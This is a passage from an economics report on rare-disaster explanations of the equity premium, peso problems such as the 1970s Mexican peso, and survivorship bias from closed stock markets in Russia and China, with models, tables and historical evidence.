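Recoveries reduce the premium because future dividends suffer less, so share prices fall less in a disaster. The slow decline reduces it further because stocks crash on the first news, when people are still fairly well off, and consumption reaches its lowest point years later. People who expect worse to come also want to save, which partly supports share prices.

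The table shows the γ that each version needs to produce a premium of 4.8 percent, which is the historical 7.2 percent divided by 1.5 to remove leverage. All versions use recursive preferences with ψ = 2.

| Version of the model | γ needed |
|---|---|
| Loss in one year, permanent | 3.0 |
| Loss over several years, permanent | 4.4 |
| Loss over several years, about half reversed | 6.4 |
| The same, with partial default on bills | 7.5 |

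At a γ of 6.4, the simple version, in which disasters are sudden and permanent, would give a premium of 47 percent. That is about ten times too high, so this version greatly exaggerates the effect of the disasters on record. The estimates are imprecise because disasters are few, but the 90 percent range for the required γ, from 5.3 to 7.8, is still entirely above the 2 to 5 that Barro considered reasonable.

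Someone with a γ of 6.4 would refuse a coin toss that could lose them an eighth of their consumption, however large the possible gain. Someone with a γ of 3 would refuse regardless of the gain only if the possible loss were more than about 29 percent. Barro and Ursua themselves call a γ of 6 implausibly high and conclude that the more realistic model needs another source of risk.

### Which way stock prices move

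In Barro's 2006 model, a greater worldwide danger raises share prices. Brad DeLong objected in *Flaws in the Rietz-Barro Explanation of the Equity Premium* (Equitable Growth, 2015) that the model implies the high share prices of 1929 and 2000 came from an unusually strong fear of economic collapse. Both were years of optimism about new technology. Barro had noted in an earlier draft, *Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (2005), that price-earnings ratios tended to be low during wars, when fear should have been high.

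DeLong also pointed out that the model has no net supply of safe assets. Every bill one household owns is another household's debt, so households as a whole cannot move their savings into safe assets. When they all want to save more, they can only bid for the trees.

Whether fear raises or lowers the price of the trees depends on ψ. Barro adopted recursive preferences in a 2009 article, and the resulting formula in Barro and Ursua simplifies to

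earnings yield = ρ − (1 − 1/ψ) × risk-adjusted growth

risk-adjusted growth = g − ½(γ−1)σ² − p[E(1−b)^(1−γ) − 1] ÷ (γ−1)

The earnings yield is the inverse of the price-earnings ratio, so a higher yield means a lower price for the same earnings. Risk-adjusted growth is the steady growth rate that people would accept in exchange for the uncertain one they face. With Barro's baseline numbers, it is 0.7 percent a year, and raising p to 2.5 percent lowers it to −0.1 percent.

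Worse prospects lower a share's price by reducing its expected payouts, but they also raise it by making people want to save more for a poorer future. The saving effect is stronger if ψ is below 1, because people are then very reluctant to let consumption fall over time, and the payout effect is stronger if ψ is above 1. The figures below use the formula with Barro's other baseline values, including γ = 4.

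| | ψ = 0.25, as in 2006 | ψ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price-earnings ratio, p = 1.7% | 19.6 | 38 |
| Price-earnings ratio, p = 2.5% | 37.0 | 33 |
| Return on bills, p = 1.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Return on bills, p = 2.5% | −0.7% | −0.4% |

With ψ = 2, a greater danger lowers share prices by about 13 percent. The equity premium is the same in both columns because in this model it depends on γ, not ψ. Changing ψ therefore corrects the direction in which share prices move without weakening the original explanation.

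Direct evidence on ψ is mixed. Robert Hall compared consumption growth with interest rates over time and put it close to zero. Jonathan Gruber used differences in tax rates between American states and got a value near 2. Nakamura and colleagues argue for a high value because, if ψ were well below 1, their model would predict that stocks surge at the start of a disaster, when they usually crash. This argument is reasonable, but it uses the behaviour of stock prices to choose ψ, so the model's success in predicting that behaviour is weaker evidence for the model.

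If ψ is high, the share prices of 1929 and 2000 imply that investors saw unusually little danger. This answers DeLong's objection and fits the mood of both years much better. But that fit isn't a test of the explanation, because nobody measured how likely investors thought a collapse was in either year.

### Why stock prices swing so much

If the disaster probability p is fixed, stock returns in Barro's model vary only as much as output and consumption do. In Barro and Ursua's data, annual consumption growth has a standard deviation of 6.4 percent, while stock returns have one of 31.7 percent. Company debt accounts for only part of the difference.

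Wachter (2008), in *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?*, combines a probability of disaster that varies over time with recursive preferences. The model needs the varying probability to make share prices move in years without a disaster, and recursive preferences to make them fall when disaster becomes more likely. Recursive preferences also raise the equity premium, because news that disaster has become more likely then raises investors' marginal utility even before any disaster occurs. Share prices fall on the same news, so investors want compensation for holding shares.

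By the simplified formula, with ψ = 2 and every change treated as permanent, p would have to move by about one percentage point in a typical year to make price-earnings ratios vary as much as they have in the United States. That is a big change when the average is 1.7 percent. With ψ = 0.25, Barro needed only a third of a point.

Gabaix's *Variable Rare Disasters* varies the severity instead. The amount that an asset would lose in a disaster changes over time, and its price changes with it. Since the premium rises much faster with the size of a loss than with its probability, modest changes in expected severity can have a large effect on it. This also makes returns partly predictable. Share prices are low when investors fear a severe loss and recover as the fear fades, so low prices tend to come before high returns. The same mechanism helps explain why highly rated companies pay noticeably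 more to borrow than the government does, since they rarely default but do so mostly in the worst of times.

A disaster can also change how likely people think another one is. In *Learning with Rare Disasters* (Wachter and Zhu, 2019), investors do not know the true probability of a disaster and raise their estimate after each one. Prices therefore fall by more than the immediate loss would justify, and the effects of a crisis last long after it ends.

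Mehra and Prescott objected to modelers' freedom to choose the crash. Modelers have even more freedom when the danger can differ every year, so these models need a measure of danger that does not come from prices. Henk Berkman, Ben Jacobsen and John Lee built one by counting international political crises and grading their severity. According to Barro and Ursua, this measure is related to stock returns, volatility and dividend yields in the way the theory predicts. That supports the direction of the effect, but a count of crises cannot show whether p moved by a tenth of a percentage point or a whole one.

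### What people expect

Barro and Ursua assume that investors' beliefs match the historical frequency of disasters. Naebi (2026) instead uses the stated beliefs of economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey whose participants give probabilities for different rates of output growth. For each quarter, Naebi uses the probability that forecasters attach to very bad outcomes as the disaster probability p in the models of Barro, of Gabaix, and of François Gourio, who added recoveries to the theory.

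All three models give similar results. The premium rises in crises, as it should, but averages about 3.3 percent, roughly half the historical American figure. Naebi describes the exercise as a conservative upper bound and concludes that disaster risk alone is probably not enough to explain the historical premium.

The shortfall is informative but not decisive. The survey shows how likely forecasters think a very bad year is, but it gives much less information about how deep or long a disaster would be. Depth matters most in these models, and a single probability for the worst range of growth does not distinguish a sharp recession from the loss of half the economy. Professional forecasters may also worry less than stockholders do, or about different things. Option prices are another source, but they combine the probability of a loss with how much investors would mind it.

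A further problem is that a model with one average household leaves out disagreement among investors. Chen, Joslin and Tran (2010) point out in *Rare Disasters and Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs* that people who fear different disasters can insure one another. Even a little insurance can greatly reduce the premium an investor requires. Suppose γ is 4 and there is a 1 percent chance that stocks and consumption will both halve, which adds 7.5 points to the premium. If insurance reduces an investor's own loss of consumption to 40 percent, that investor needs only about 3.4 points to hold the same stocks. The sellers of the insurance take on more risk, but they think the disaster is unlikely. The insurance works only if they can pay after the disaster, which is doubtful in the worst cases.

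### How much of the premium disasters explain

The low interest rate is weaker evidence for the theory than the premium is. Barro and Ursua chose the rate of impatience so that their model would give a risk-free rate of 1 percent, and they say that matching this rate is not a test of the model. The premium is harder to match because impatience does not affect it and studies of other behaviour limit the choice of γ.

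Disasters help explain the size of the equity premium. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that disasters make the premium about ten times larger than it would be without them at the same γ, even though disasters unfold slowly and economies recover half the loss. But that result requires a γ of 6.4. With a γ of 3, close to what most studies support, the same model would leave more than half of the premium unexplained. Barro and Jin (2016) add lasting changes in the economy's growth rate as a second source of risk and find that these contribute moderately.

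## What is a peso problem, and how large is the error it causes?

Economists test disaster models against average past returns. If investors feared a disaster that never came, those averages include the reward for bearing the risk but none of the losses. Economists call this a peso problem, after a 1970s puzzle in the market for Mexican pesos.

### The Mexican peso

Mexico held the peso at 8 US cents from 1954 until 1976. In the last years of that period, traders could agree on a price for buying or selling pesos some months later, and that price was usually below 8 cents. As forecasts, these prices were repeatedly too low, because the peso stayed at 8 cents. The government let the peso float in late August 1976, and it went into what the National Security Archive, a research institute, calls a "rapid free-fall".

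A made-up example shows how the traders could have been right. Suppose the peso has a 5 percent chance each month of dropping from 8 cents to 5. A fair price for next month's peso is then 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 5 = 7.85 cents. In 19 months out of 20, the peso stays at 8 cents and the price is 0.15 cents too low. In the twentieth, the price is 2.85 cents too high, which exactly cancels the 19 small errors. An economist whose data stop before the twentieth month sees only the small errors.

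The usual test of whether such a market was efficient checked whether its forward prices were right on average. Rogoff (1980), in *Essays on expectations and exchange rate volatility*, ran tests of this kind on currency futures, including peso contracts. Krasker (1980), in *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, argued that the standard tests are not always valid when there is a small chance of a large change in the exchange rate. They would fail badly in the example above, because the nineteen errors are identical. With no spread in the errors, a conventional test would treat the traders' mistake as a certainty. Krasker studied the trade in German marks against pounds during the hyperinflation of the 1920s, when the rare event could be good news because a currency reform might suddenly stop the inflation.

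Maurice Obstfeld's *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* (1987) models the same problem. Its traders are rational, yet their errors look predictable in hindsight, and forward prices can even predict a move in the wrong direction.

### Fair pay and good luck

A peso problem is a misleading sample average that arises because an event investors rightly feared did not occur in the sample. If the event has a yearly probability p, an asset's true expected return is

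(1 − p) × average return in quiet years + p × average return in disaster years

A quiet sample measures only the first of these averages, so it overstates the expected return by p times the difference between them.

A peso problem requires that the danger investors feared was real. If there had been no danger, the average from the quiet period would be correct and the investors would have been mistaken, but the returns would look the same. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) points out that a market can look flawed when it is not, because its prices allow for extreme outcomes.

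Many economists use the term more loosely. Martin Evans's survey *Peso Problems* (1996) applies it whenever the possibility of a sudden shift in the economy affects what rational investors expect. This broader meaning includes the risk premium itself, so it covers both fair compensation for bearing the risk of a loss and the extra return that appears only because the loss has not yet happened.

The two-state example from the start of this report separates compensation for risk from luck. The risky claim sells for 1.06 and the safe one for 1.14. In an ordinary year both pay 1, so the risky claim returns 6.6 percentage points more. Its expected advantage, with disasters occurring at their true rate, is 5.7 points, which is compensation for risk. The remaining 0.9 of a point is luck. If investors did not mind risk at all (γ = 0), the risky claim would sell for 0.99 and the safe one for 1. The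 risky claim would still return about 1 point more in quiet years, entirely through luck.

### The size of the error

The economist John Campbell observed in 2000 that Rietz's rare crashes create a peso problem whenever the sample contains no crash. Barro worked out how large it would be in his own model. For the equity premium with leverage, a sample without disasters overstates the truth by

(1 + λ) × p × (1 − f) × Eb

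where λ is the ratio of company debt to equity. With λ = 0.5, p = 1.7 percent, f = 0.4 and an average loss Eb of 29 percent, this is 1.5 × 0.017 × 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.4 of a percentage point. The true premium in the model is 5.4 percent.

The error in the equity premium is small partly because a sample without disasters overstates returns on bills as well as stocks. It overstates average stock returns by 0.63 percentage points and bill returns by 0.2 points, and only the difference affects the premium. The error in economic growth is proportionally larger. The model economy grows by 2.0 percent a year on average, but by 2.5 percent in a sample without disasters.

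The main reason, though, is that the missing loss counts in the average only at its actual size, while investors set prices according to how much the loss would hurt. In Barro's baseline, stockholders lose an average of 0.29 per unit invested when a disaster strikes. Weighted by marginal utility, the same losses average about 3.7, nearly thirteen times as much. The premium investors demand for disaster risk is therefore much larger than their expected loss from disasters.

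If all disasters are the same size, Barro's formula implies that the share of the observed disaster premium due to luck is (1 − b)^γ, which is one divided by the value of a unit of consumption in the disaster.

| Share of consumption lost | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 66% |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 6% |

So luck accounts for most of the disaster premium when the feared event is mild, but very little when it is severe. Luck also matters more if people are less risk averse than Barro assumed. With γ = 3, the error is still 0.4 percentage points, but the true premium is only 2.4 percent.

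In Barro and Ursúa's later records, the yearly chance of a disaster is about 3.6 percent and the average loss is 22 percent. With these inputs, the same formula gives a larger error of 0.7 percentage points, or 1.2 points if bills never default. The calculation also holds p fixed, but if p falls during the sample, share prices can rise, which raises returns further. In the version of the model with ψ = 2, a fall in p from 2.5 to 1.7 percent raises the price-earnings ratio from 33 to 38. Spread over fifty years, that would add nearly 0.3 percentage points a year to returns.

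Actual returns are roughly consistent with a small effect on the premium. In the seven large economies that Barro examined, stocks earned 7.1 percent a year over the long samples, which include wars and depressions, and 8.7 percent from 1954 to 2004. Bill returns rose by a similar amount, so the gap between stock and bill returns stayed at about 7 points. This is weak evidence, because annual returns vary so much that fifty years of data from one country leave a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to detect an error of 0.4 points.

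### How little a quiet sample proves

If disasters strike at a constant yearly rate p, the chance of escaping them for n years is e^(−pn).

| Yearly probability | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 1.7% | 84% | 43% | 18% |
| 3.6% | 70% | 17% | 3% |

At Barro's disaster rate of 1.7 percent a year, a country has a 43 percent chance of going 50 years without a disaster. It would take about 176 years without one for that chance to fall below 5 percent, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. Fifty years without a disaster is too short a record to reject even a rate of 5 percent a year.

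If someone starts out thinking that annual disaster rates of 1.7 percent and 0.2 percent are equally likely, ten years without a disaster lower the probability they give to the higher rate from 50 to 46 percent. Fifty years without one lower it to 32 percent.

Looking at many countries helps less than it seems to, because the worst disasters tend to strike many of them at once. Barro notes that one could count just three worldwide shocks in the twentieth century, the two world wars and the Great Depression, which is a rate of 3 percent a year. At that rate, the world has a 22 percent chance of going fifty years without such a shock, however many countries are in the sample.

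A calm period can also make extreme outcomes look rarer than they are. Kurtosis measures how common extreme values are, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. For growth in output per person from 1954 to 2004, Barro found kurtosis between 2.4 and 3.9 in the seven economies, and standard tests did not reject a normal distribution. Over 1890–2004, kurtosis was 41 for Germany and 49 for Japan, and the same tests did reject it.

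### A test with currency options

Researchers can use option prices to study a feared loss that has not occurred, because an option can insure against it. In *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2008) studied the carry trade this way. The carry trade is a popular form of currency speculation in which an investor borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. The investor gains the difference in interest unless the exchange rate moves against them enough to wipe it out.

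From 1976 to mid-2009, a carry trade diversified across many currencies earned an average of 4.8 percent a year. American stocks earned 5.8 percent more than Treasury bills, but with about three times the volatility. The carry trade's returns were not significantly correlated with the stock market, consumption growth or other standard measures of risk. A peso problem was a natural explanation to consider, since traders may have been earning a reward for the risk of a currency crash that had not happened.

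If so, insurance against a crash should be expensive, and a trader who bought it every month should lose most of the profit. The first version of the paper, from June 2008, found no statistically significant difference between the earnings of insured and uninsured trades. It concluded that a peso problem could not be a major cause of the profits.

Burnside and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a September 2010 revision, published in 2011. In their data on six currencies from 1987 to April 2009, the uninsured trade earned 2.96 percent a year and the insured trade earned 1.58 percent. They then asked what kind of event would make both figures fair.

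Neither trade requires any money at the start, so the pricing rule says that its gains and losses, each weighted by probability and marginal utility, must add up to zero:

(1 − p) × average weighted gain in normal months + p × M′ × loss in the feared month = 0

Here M′ is marginal utility in the feared month. Both p and M′ are the same for the two trades, so the ratio of their losses must equal the ratio of their weighted gains. The insured trader's loss is capped at an average of 1.05 percent of the sum at stake. The uninsured trade gains nearly twice as much in normal months, so its loss in the feared month should be about twice as large, an estimated 2.2 percent. That is barely worse than an ordinary bad month. The broader carry trade lost 8.9 percent in March 1991.

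Such a small loss can justify the profits only if it comes at a terrible time. If the probability of a disaster is 1.7 percent a year, M′ is about 93 times its normal level. At that probability, there would be a 68 percent chance of seeing no disaster in the 268 months of data, so the absence of one is not surprising.

Burnside and colleagues recognised that their method can always produce some loss and some M′ that fit the carry trade, so they checked it by repeating the calculation for American stocks, with and without insurance. Insurance turned an average gain of 6.9 percent a year into a loss of 4.8 percent. The implied loss on stocks in the feared month was 19 percent, and M′ was about 68 times normal. The two estimates of M′ do not differ significantly, but the test is lenient because the carry-trade estimate has a standard error of 47.5.

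Both values of M′ are very high. At γ = 4, marginal utility of 93 times normal implies a 68 percent fall in consumption, slightly more than in the worst of Barro's 60 disasters. In Barro's baseline, a unit of consumption is worth about eight times as much in the average disaster as in normal times. A more frequent event would lower the estimate, but M′ is still about 12 when the event is so likely that the chance of 268 months without one is only 5 percent. Burnside and colleagues do not rule out that there is no peso event and that marginal utility responds to ordinary risks in a more complicated way than their model allows.

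Burnside and colleagues use "peso problem" in the wide sense. In the narrow sense, the problem here is very small, because a 2.2 percent loss with a 1.7 percent chance of happening each year lowers the carry trader's average profit of nearly 3 percentage points a year by only about 0.04 of a point. If their account is right, almost all of the profit is fair compensation for risk.

### Quiet years and AI

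No return series contains a survivable AI catastrophe large enough to count as a disaster. Any danger from AI is also recent, so the calm decades before capable systems existed provide no evidence about its size. Even if the danger had been 5 percent a year for the past four years, there would be an 82 percent chance that nothing had happened yet.

We also cannot tell from average returns whether investors feared such an event. Suppose they believed in a 0.2 percent yearly chance that AI would halve both consumption and the value of stocks. With γ = 4 and safe bills, this would add about 1.6 points a year to the premium seen in quiet years, of which 0.1 is luck. American stock returns had a standard deviation of 18 percent from 1954 to 2004, so a ten-year average has a standard error of nearly 6 points. It would take about 500 years of returns for the extra 1.6 points to equal two standard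 errors. Over a short period, a new fear could even lower average returns, because share prices fall when it takes hold in models with ψ above 1.

Collecting more data would not solve the peso problem for an event that ends the world. Barro includes a chance of such an event in the 2005 draft of his model, and he notes that he calculates returns on the condition that it has not happened "(within sample!)". Every return series that anyone will ever study meets that condition, however likely the event was.

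## How much do closed stock markets, such as Russia's and China's, distort the record?

Russia's stock market disappeared in 1917 and China's in 1949, while investors elsewhere carried on. An average taken only from markets that lasted suffers from survivorship bias, the error caused by leaving failed markets, firms or countries out of the data. Unlike in a peso problem, the feared event did happen, but in markets left out of the data. Estimates of how much this bias inflates the measured equity premium range from about a tenth of a percentage point to a third of the premium.

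### Russia

Shares began trading in St Petersburg in the early 1830s. Goetzmann and Huang (2015), in *Momentum in Imperial Russia*, rebuilt the exchange's prices from newspapers and finance ministry yearbooks. Their data cover 206 companies at the peak in April 1912, while a similar reconstruction of the old New York exchange never covers more than 114. From 1865 to July 1914, Russian stocks returned 5.78 percent a year, enough to turn one ruble into about 16, and New York stocks returned 5.82 percent.

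An investor comparing the records of the New York and St Petersburg stock exchanges in mid-1914 would have had little reason to prefer New York. The St Petersburg exchange closed that July because of the First World War, reopened for two months in 1917 and then stayed shut for 74 years, and anyone who had kept their shares lost everything.

Abroad, most of the losses were on bonds. The French government had encouraged its citizens to lend to Russia, and about 1.6 million of them registered claims in 1919. *Why Do Investors Still Hope* (Oosterlinck, 2004) cites estimates that Russian securities made up a third of all foreign securities in France and about 4.5 percent of French private wealth.

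On 8 February 1918 the Soviet government repudiated the tsarist state's debts. The next day, a Russian bond issued in 1906 still sold in Paris for 55 percent of its face value. It never fell below 45 percent over the next two years, and it reached 62.5 percent in October 1919. A German bond traded in London during the Second World War averaged less than 20 percent. The Russian bond's price moved mostly with the chances of a rescue.

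| Event | Return on the 1906 bond |
|---|---|
| Rumours of repudiation, January 1918 | −8.9% in a week |
| Repudiation decree, 8 February 1918 | 0% that day |
| Rumours of a counter-revolution, April 1918 | +8.7% that day |
| Ukraine promises to pay some interest, September 1918 | +5.3% that day |
| Soviet government offers to discuss the debt, December 1918 | +9.2% in a week |

The Ukrainian promise came on the day the Allies began their final offensive against Germany, so it may not have caused the rise.

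Oosterlinck argues that bondholders had sensible reasons to hope for repayment. The Bolsheviks might lose the civil war to generals who had promised to honour the debt. New states such as Poland might take over a share of it. France might reimburse its citizens, as it had in the 1860s for about half of what they had put into Mexican bonds that a new government refused to recognise. A price of 55 percent implies that buyers hoped for more than half, since a guaranteed payment of half would have been worth at most 50 percent.

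This is a peso problem in reverse, because prices reflected possible good news that never came. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane (2006) reached the same conclusion after statistically separating shocks to the whole French market from shocks specific to the repudiation. Investors' hopes also differed between countries. A bond listed in both Paris and London sold at clearly different prices, because wartime rules prevented traders from buying in one city and selling in the other, and because investors expected different things from the French and British governments.

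The Paris price overstates what bondholders as a group could have recovered by selling. In December 1917 a French financial newspaper reported that sellers of Russian bonds could find no buyers, and trading almost stopped again in early 1919.

*Russian loans never die* (Toussaint, 2017) reports that the tsarist bonds kept trading until the 1990s. In 1986 Britain and the Soviet Union dropped their old claims against each other, and Britain paid its claimants out of tsarist money held in London. In 1997 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million. French investors had put 15 to 18 billion gold francs into Russian securities before the war, so the payment was less than 1 percent of the original sum at the 1997 price of gold. It included nothing for eighty years of lost interest.

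### China

Shanghai's stock market lost most of its value in the decades before the Communists reached the city. People had traded shares there since the late 1860s, and its exchange for foreign-registered companies became one of the most active in the world. Taylor, in *The Fall of the Shanghai Stock Exchange*, estimates that the market was worth about $1.5 billion in 1925, during a boom in rubber shares, and about $50 million at the end of 1947, a fall of about 97 percent. Part of that fall may reflect companies leaving the exchange, which lowers the market's total value without causing shareholders a loss.

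The Japanese army shut the Shanghai stock exchange in December 1941. It reopened in September 1946 with 20 stocks. The Nationalist government closed it in August 1948 during a currency reform and let it reopen in March 1949, two months before the Communists closed it. Shanghai did not have a stock exchange again until 1990.

Share prices in Shanghai were not useful as a warning because hyperinflation drove them up. In May 1947 a share in Ewo Cotton Mills cost 75,000 Chinese dollars in Shanghai and 10 Hong Kong dollars in Hong Kong. Taylor used Hong Kong prices, which are more informative, to build an index of Shanghai companies.

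| | July 1947 | May 1948 | April 1949 | December 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai companies traded in Hong Kong | 94.3 | 193.4 | 63.9 | 22.7 |
| All Hong Kong stocks | 38.8 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 40.7 |

Taylor writes that a Communist victory was clearly coming by 1947, yet shares in the Shanghai companies doubled in price over the following ten months. Either the outcome was less obvious at the time or investors thought they could work with the new government, as many said. Prices then fell by two-thirds in the year before the exchange closed. By the end of 1953 the index was 88 percent below its peak.

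Investors who moved their wealth in time kept some of it. Many Shanghai industrialists moved their cotton mills to Hong Kong. In a later article, Taylor disputes the common view that Shanghai's investors lost everything. Jardine Matheson, the largest British investor in China, had closed or sold all its Chinese businesses by 1954, at a heavy loss. By 1956, the state had absorbed the firms of Chinese owners who stayed. It paid these owners 5 percent a year on an official valuation until 1966.

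Some foreign owners recovered a little through their governments. In 1979 China agreed to pay the United States $80.5 million for American claims of about $197 million, or 41 cents on the dollar, thirty years after the losses. In 1987 it agreed to pay Britain about £23.5 million.

### How survival raises the average

Suppose a stock market returns 7 percent every year it survives, but has a 1 percent chance each year of a total loss. Its expected return is 0.99 × 1.07 − 1, or 5.9 percent. Markets that survive all show 7 percent returns, so their average overstates the expected return by about 1 percentage point.

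In this example, failure does not depend on how the market was doing beforehand. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, studied markets that fail because their prices have fallen too far. In their model, the price follows a random path, and if it ever touches a lower bound, the market fails and drops out of the data.

A small example shows the effect. An index stands two steps above the bound, and each year it moves one step up or one step down with equal probability, so its expected gain is zero. After two years there are four equally likely histories:

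- Two rises take the index to 4.
- A rise and then a fall take it back to 2.
- A fall and then a rise also take it back to 2.
- Two falls take it to 0, and the market disappears.

The four histories average 2, which is where the index started, but the three that survive average 2.67. A historian who has data only from the surviving markets would conclude that investors could expect a gain.

In the full model, the logarithm of the price grows by an average of μ a year, with volatility σ. Let x be the distance from the price to the bound, measured in logarithms. The chance that the market ever fails is

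F = e^(−2μx/σ²)

and among the markets that never fail, average growth at that moment is

μ + 2μ × F ÷ (1 − F)

The second term is the bias. The figures below assume a volatility of 20 percent and a market that fails if its price drops 80 percent below today's level.

| True growth (μ) | Chance of ever failing (F) | Bias, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 0.3 |
| 2% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 45% | 1.6 |

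Survivorship bias shrinks as the price rises further above the level at which the market would close. Brown and his co-authors found that average returns in a surviving market therefore tend to be higher at the start of the record than at the end.

The bias also grows with volatility. Raising volatility to 30 percent in the middle row increases the chance of failure from 20 to 49 percent and the bias from 1.0 to 3.8 points. Among surviving markets, the more volatile ones would therefore show higher average returns even if investors demanded no reward for risk. Brown and colleagues pointed out that this effect could account for part of the equity premium.

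Survivorship bias also makes markets look as if they reliably recover from crashes, because those that did not recover are missing from the record. *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (Goetzmann, 2000) gives the example of Britain in the early 1970s, when share prices plunged. Investors who bought at the bottom did very well, but nobody can now tell how likely that outcome was.

### Thirty-nine markets

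Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann tested whether the United States was an unusually lucky survivor by collecting share prices for 39 countries from the 1920s onwards. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of their working paper, reports that American stock prices rose 4.73 percent a year in real terms, compared with a median of 1.5 percent for the other countries. Their published article, *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999), covers 1921 to 1996 and lowers the American figure to 4.3 percent, the highest of any country, and the median to 0.8 percent.

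The median exaggerates the gap between American and foreign returns for an investor who could spread money around the world, because it gives small markets the same weight as large ones. When Jorion and Goetzmann weighted countries by the size of their economies, markets outside the United States gained 3.39 percent a year, about 1 point less than the American market. Goetzmann considers that difference too small to explain the equity premium puzzle.

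The working paper also calculates the real price gain of a world index from 1921 to 1995 in three ways, which shows how much the result depends on the treatment of interrupted markets.

| Treatment of interruptions | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Count each market only since its last interruption | 5.35% |
| Bridge temporary closures, but leave out markets that closed for good | 4.86% |
| Include every market, and assume that one that fails loses half its value | 4.74% |

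Over 74 years, 1 dollar grows to about 47 at the highest of these rates and about 31 at the lowest. Most of the difference comes from leaving out data from before temporary closures, and the markets that closed permanently account for only 0.12 of a percentage point. Assuming a loss of half is too mild for Russia, where shareholders lost everything, but assuming total losses would probably lower the index's annual return by only about another 0.1 of a point.

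Falling prices gave only an unclear warning of these failures. Markets that became extinct fell by 27 percent in the year before trading stopped, while those that later reopened fell by 16 percent. An investor who saw a fall of 20 percent could not have known whether the market would reopen.

Starting a market's record at its latest reopening can be very misleading. Many of the "emerging markets" that became popular with American investors in the 1990s had existed decades earlier and collapsed. Goetzmann and Jorion found earlier prices for 11 of them. The return was 1.3 percent a year before the official start of the data and 23.7 percent a year afterwards. Improvements in some of these economies may explain part of the gap, but simulations in Goetzmann and Jorion (1999), *Re-Emerging Markets*, produce lower returns before the reopening even without any improvement.

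Jorion and Goetzmann's evidence mostly leaves out dividends, which is its biggest weakness. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2006) note in *The Worldwide Equity Premium* that, apart from the United States and Britain, only four of the markets had dividend figures from before 1970. Over the long run, dividends contribute about as much to returns as the equity premium, and they vary considerably between countries. So a country with modest price gains may still have paid its shareholders well in dividends.

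### How large can the bias be?

Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, derived a general relationship between a market's chance of survival and the bias in its average return. They concluded that for the bias to be large, markets would have to fail much more often than they have.

| Yearly chance of total loss | Bias, in points a year | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
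| 0.1% | about 0.1 | 90% |
| 1% | about 1 | 37% |
| 3% | about 3 | 5% |
| 6% | about 6 | 0.2% |

Survivorship bias could explain the whole American premium of about 6 points only if markets were so fragile that just one in 500 lasted a century. Dimson and his co-authors quote the economist Zvi Bodie as saying that there were 36 active stock markets in 1900. The latest edition of their yearbook has 21 countries with continuous investment histories since then. Even if the other 15 markets had all been total losses, the failure rate would be only about 0.4 percent a year.

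Like Barro's disasters, these failures came in clusters, so the estimate is rough. If the Second World War had gone differently, many more markets might have closed at once. But the century's history would have had to be very different for the rate to come anywhere near 6 percent.

*Is the United States a Lucky Survivor* (van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues, 2025) finds a much larger bias. It estimates that survivorship explains about a third of the American equity premium over the past century, which would be roughly 2 percentage points. The paper models an investor who estimates the risk of a crash in the United States partly from crashes in other countries. A 2020 draft by van Binsbergen and colleagues attributed the gap between the returns investors expected and received to luck, because crashes were rarer than investors had reason to expect, and to learning, because investors gradually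 came to see the United States as safer than other countries. That change in beliefs would have raised share prices and added to past returns.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Li and Xu measure how often markets disappear, whereas the later study counts any crash that could have happened but did not. Much of the bias it finds is therefore what this report calls a peso problem. The later study also relies on a judgement about how much an American investor should have learned from foreign crashes, the same judgement that makes Barro's disaster estimates uncertain.

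### Putting the failures back

The most direct way to remove the bias is to include the markets that failed. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's early work left out failed markets, and critics objected to the absence of markets such as Russia's. Their world index now covers 90 countries from 1900, including Russia and China. Investment Officer, a trade publication, reports that the 2026 data include total losses in China in 1949 and in Russia in 1917 and 2022.

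The 2022 entry shows that a total loss can depend on where the investor lives. After Russia invaded Ukraine, foreigners could no longer sell their Russian shares, and index compilers valued them at practically zero. The companies kept operating, and Russians kept trading the same shares in Moscow.

Adding a total loss changes the world average very little. If a market with 5 percent of the world's stock market value had vanished once between 1900 and 2025, the loss would have lowered the world's return by about 0.04 percentage points a year. CBS News, summarising a study of 19 countries, reported a similarly small effect on the equity premium, about 0.1 percent. However, some losses are still missing from the data. Morningstar (2020) noted that the Dimson data had begun to include Chinese stocks from 1900, but not Chinese bonds, because nobody has the prices.

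Studying only the United States, the most successful survivor, distorts the record more than leaving out closed markets does. The CFA Institute puts the long-run real return on stocks at about 4.3 percent a year outside the United States, against 6.6 percent for American stocks. Closed markets explain little of this difference, which arises mostly because American stocks did better than those of other countries whose markets survived. In 2006 Dimson and colleagues warned that projecting future returns from the American record was like predicting the return on Microsoft's shares from the company's exceptional past.

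They also identified an "easy data" bias, the habit of using figures that are easy to obtain and leave out wars and their aftermath. For 16 countries, they compared the most widely cited earlier sources with their own data for the whole twentieth century. The earlier sources gave stock returns averaging 3 percentage points a year higher. One British index for 1919–1935 used 30 stocks chosen from the largest companies of 1935, so it contained only firms that had done well. Correcting this cut the measured British premium for those years from 10.6 to 5.2 percent.

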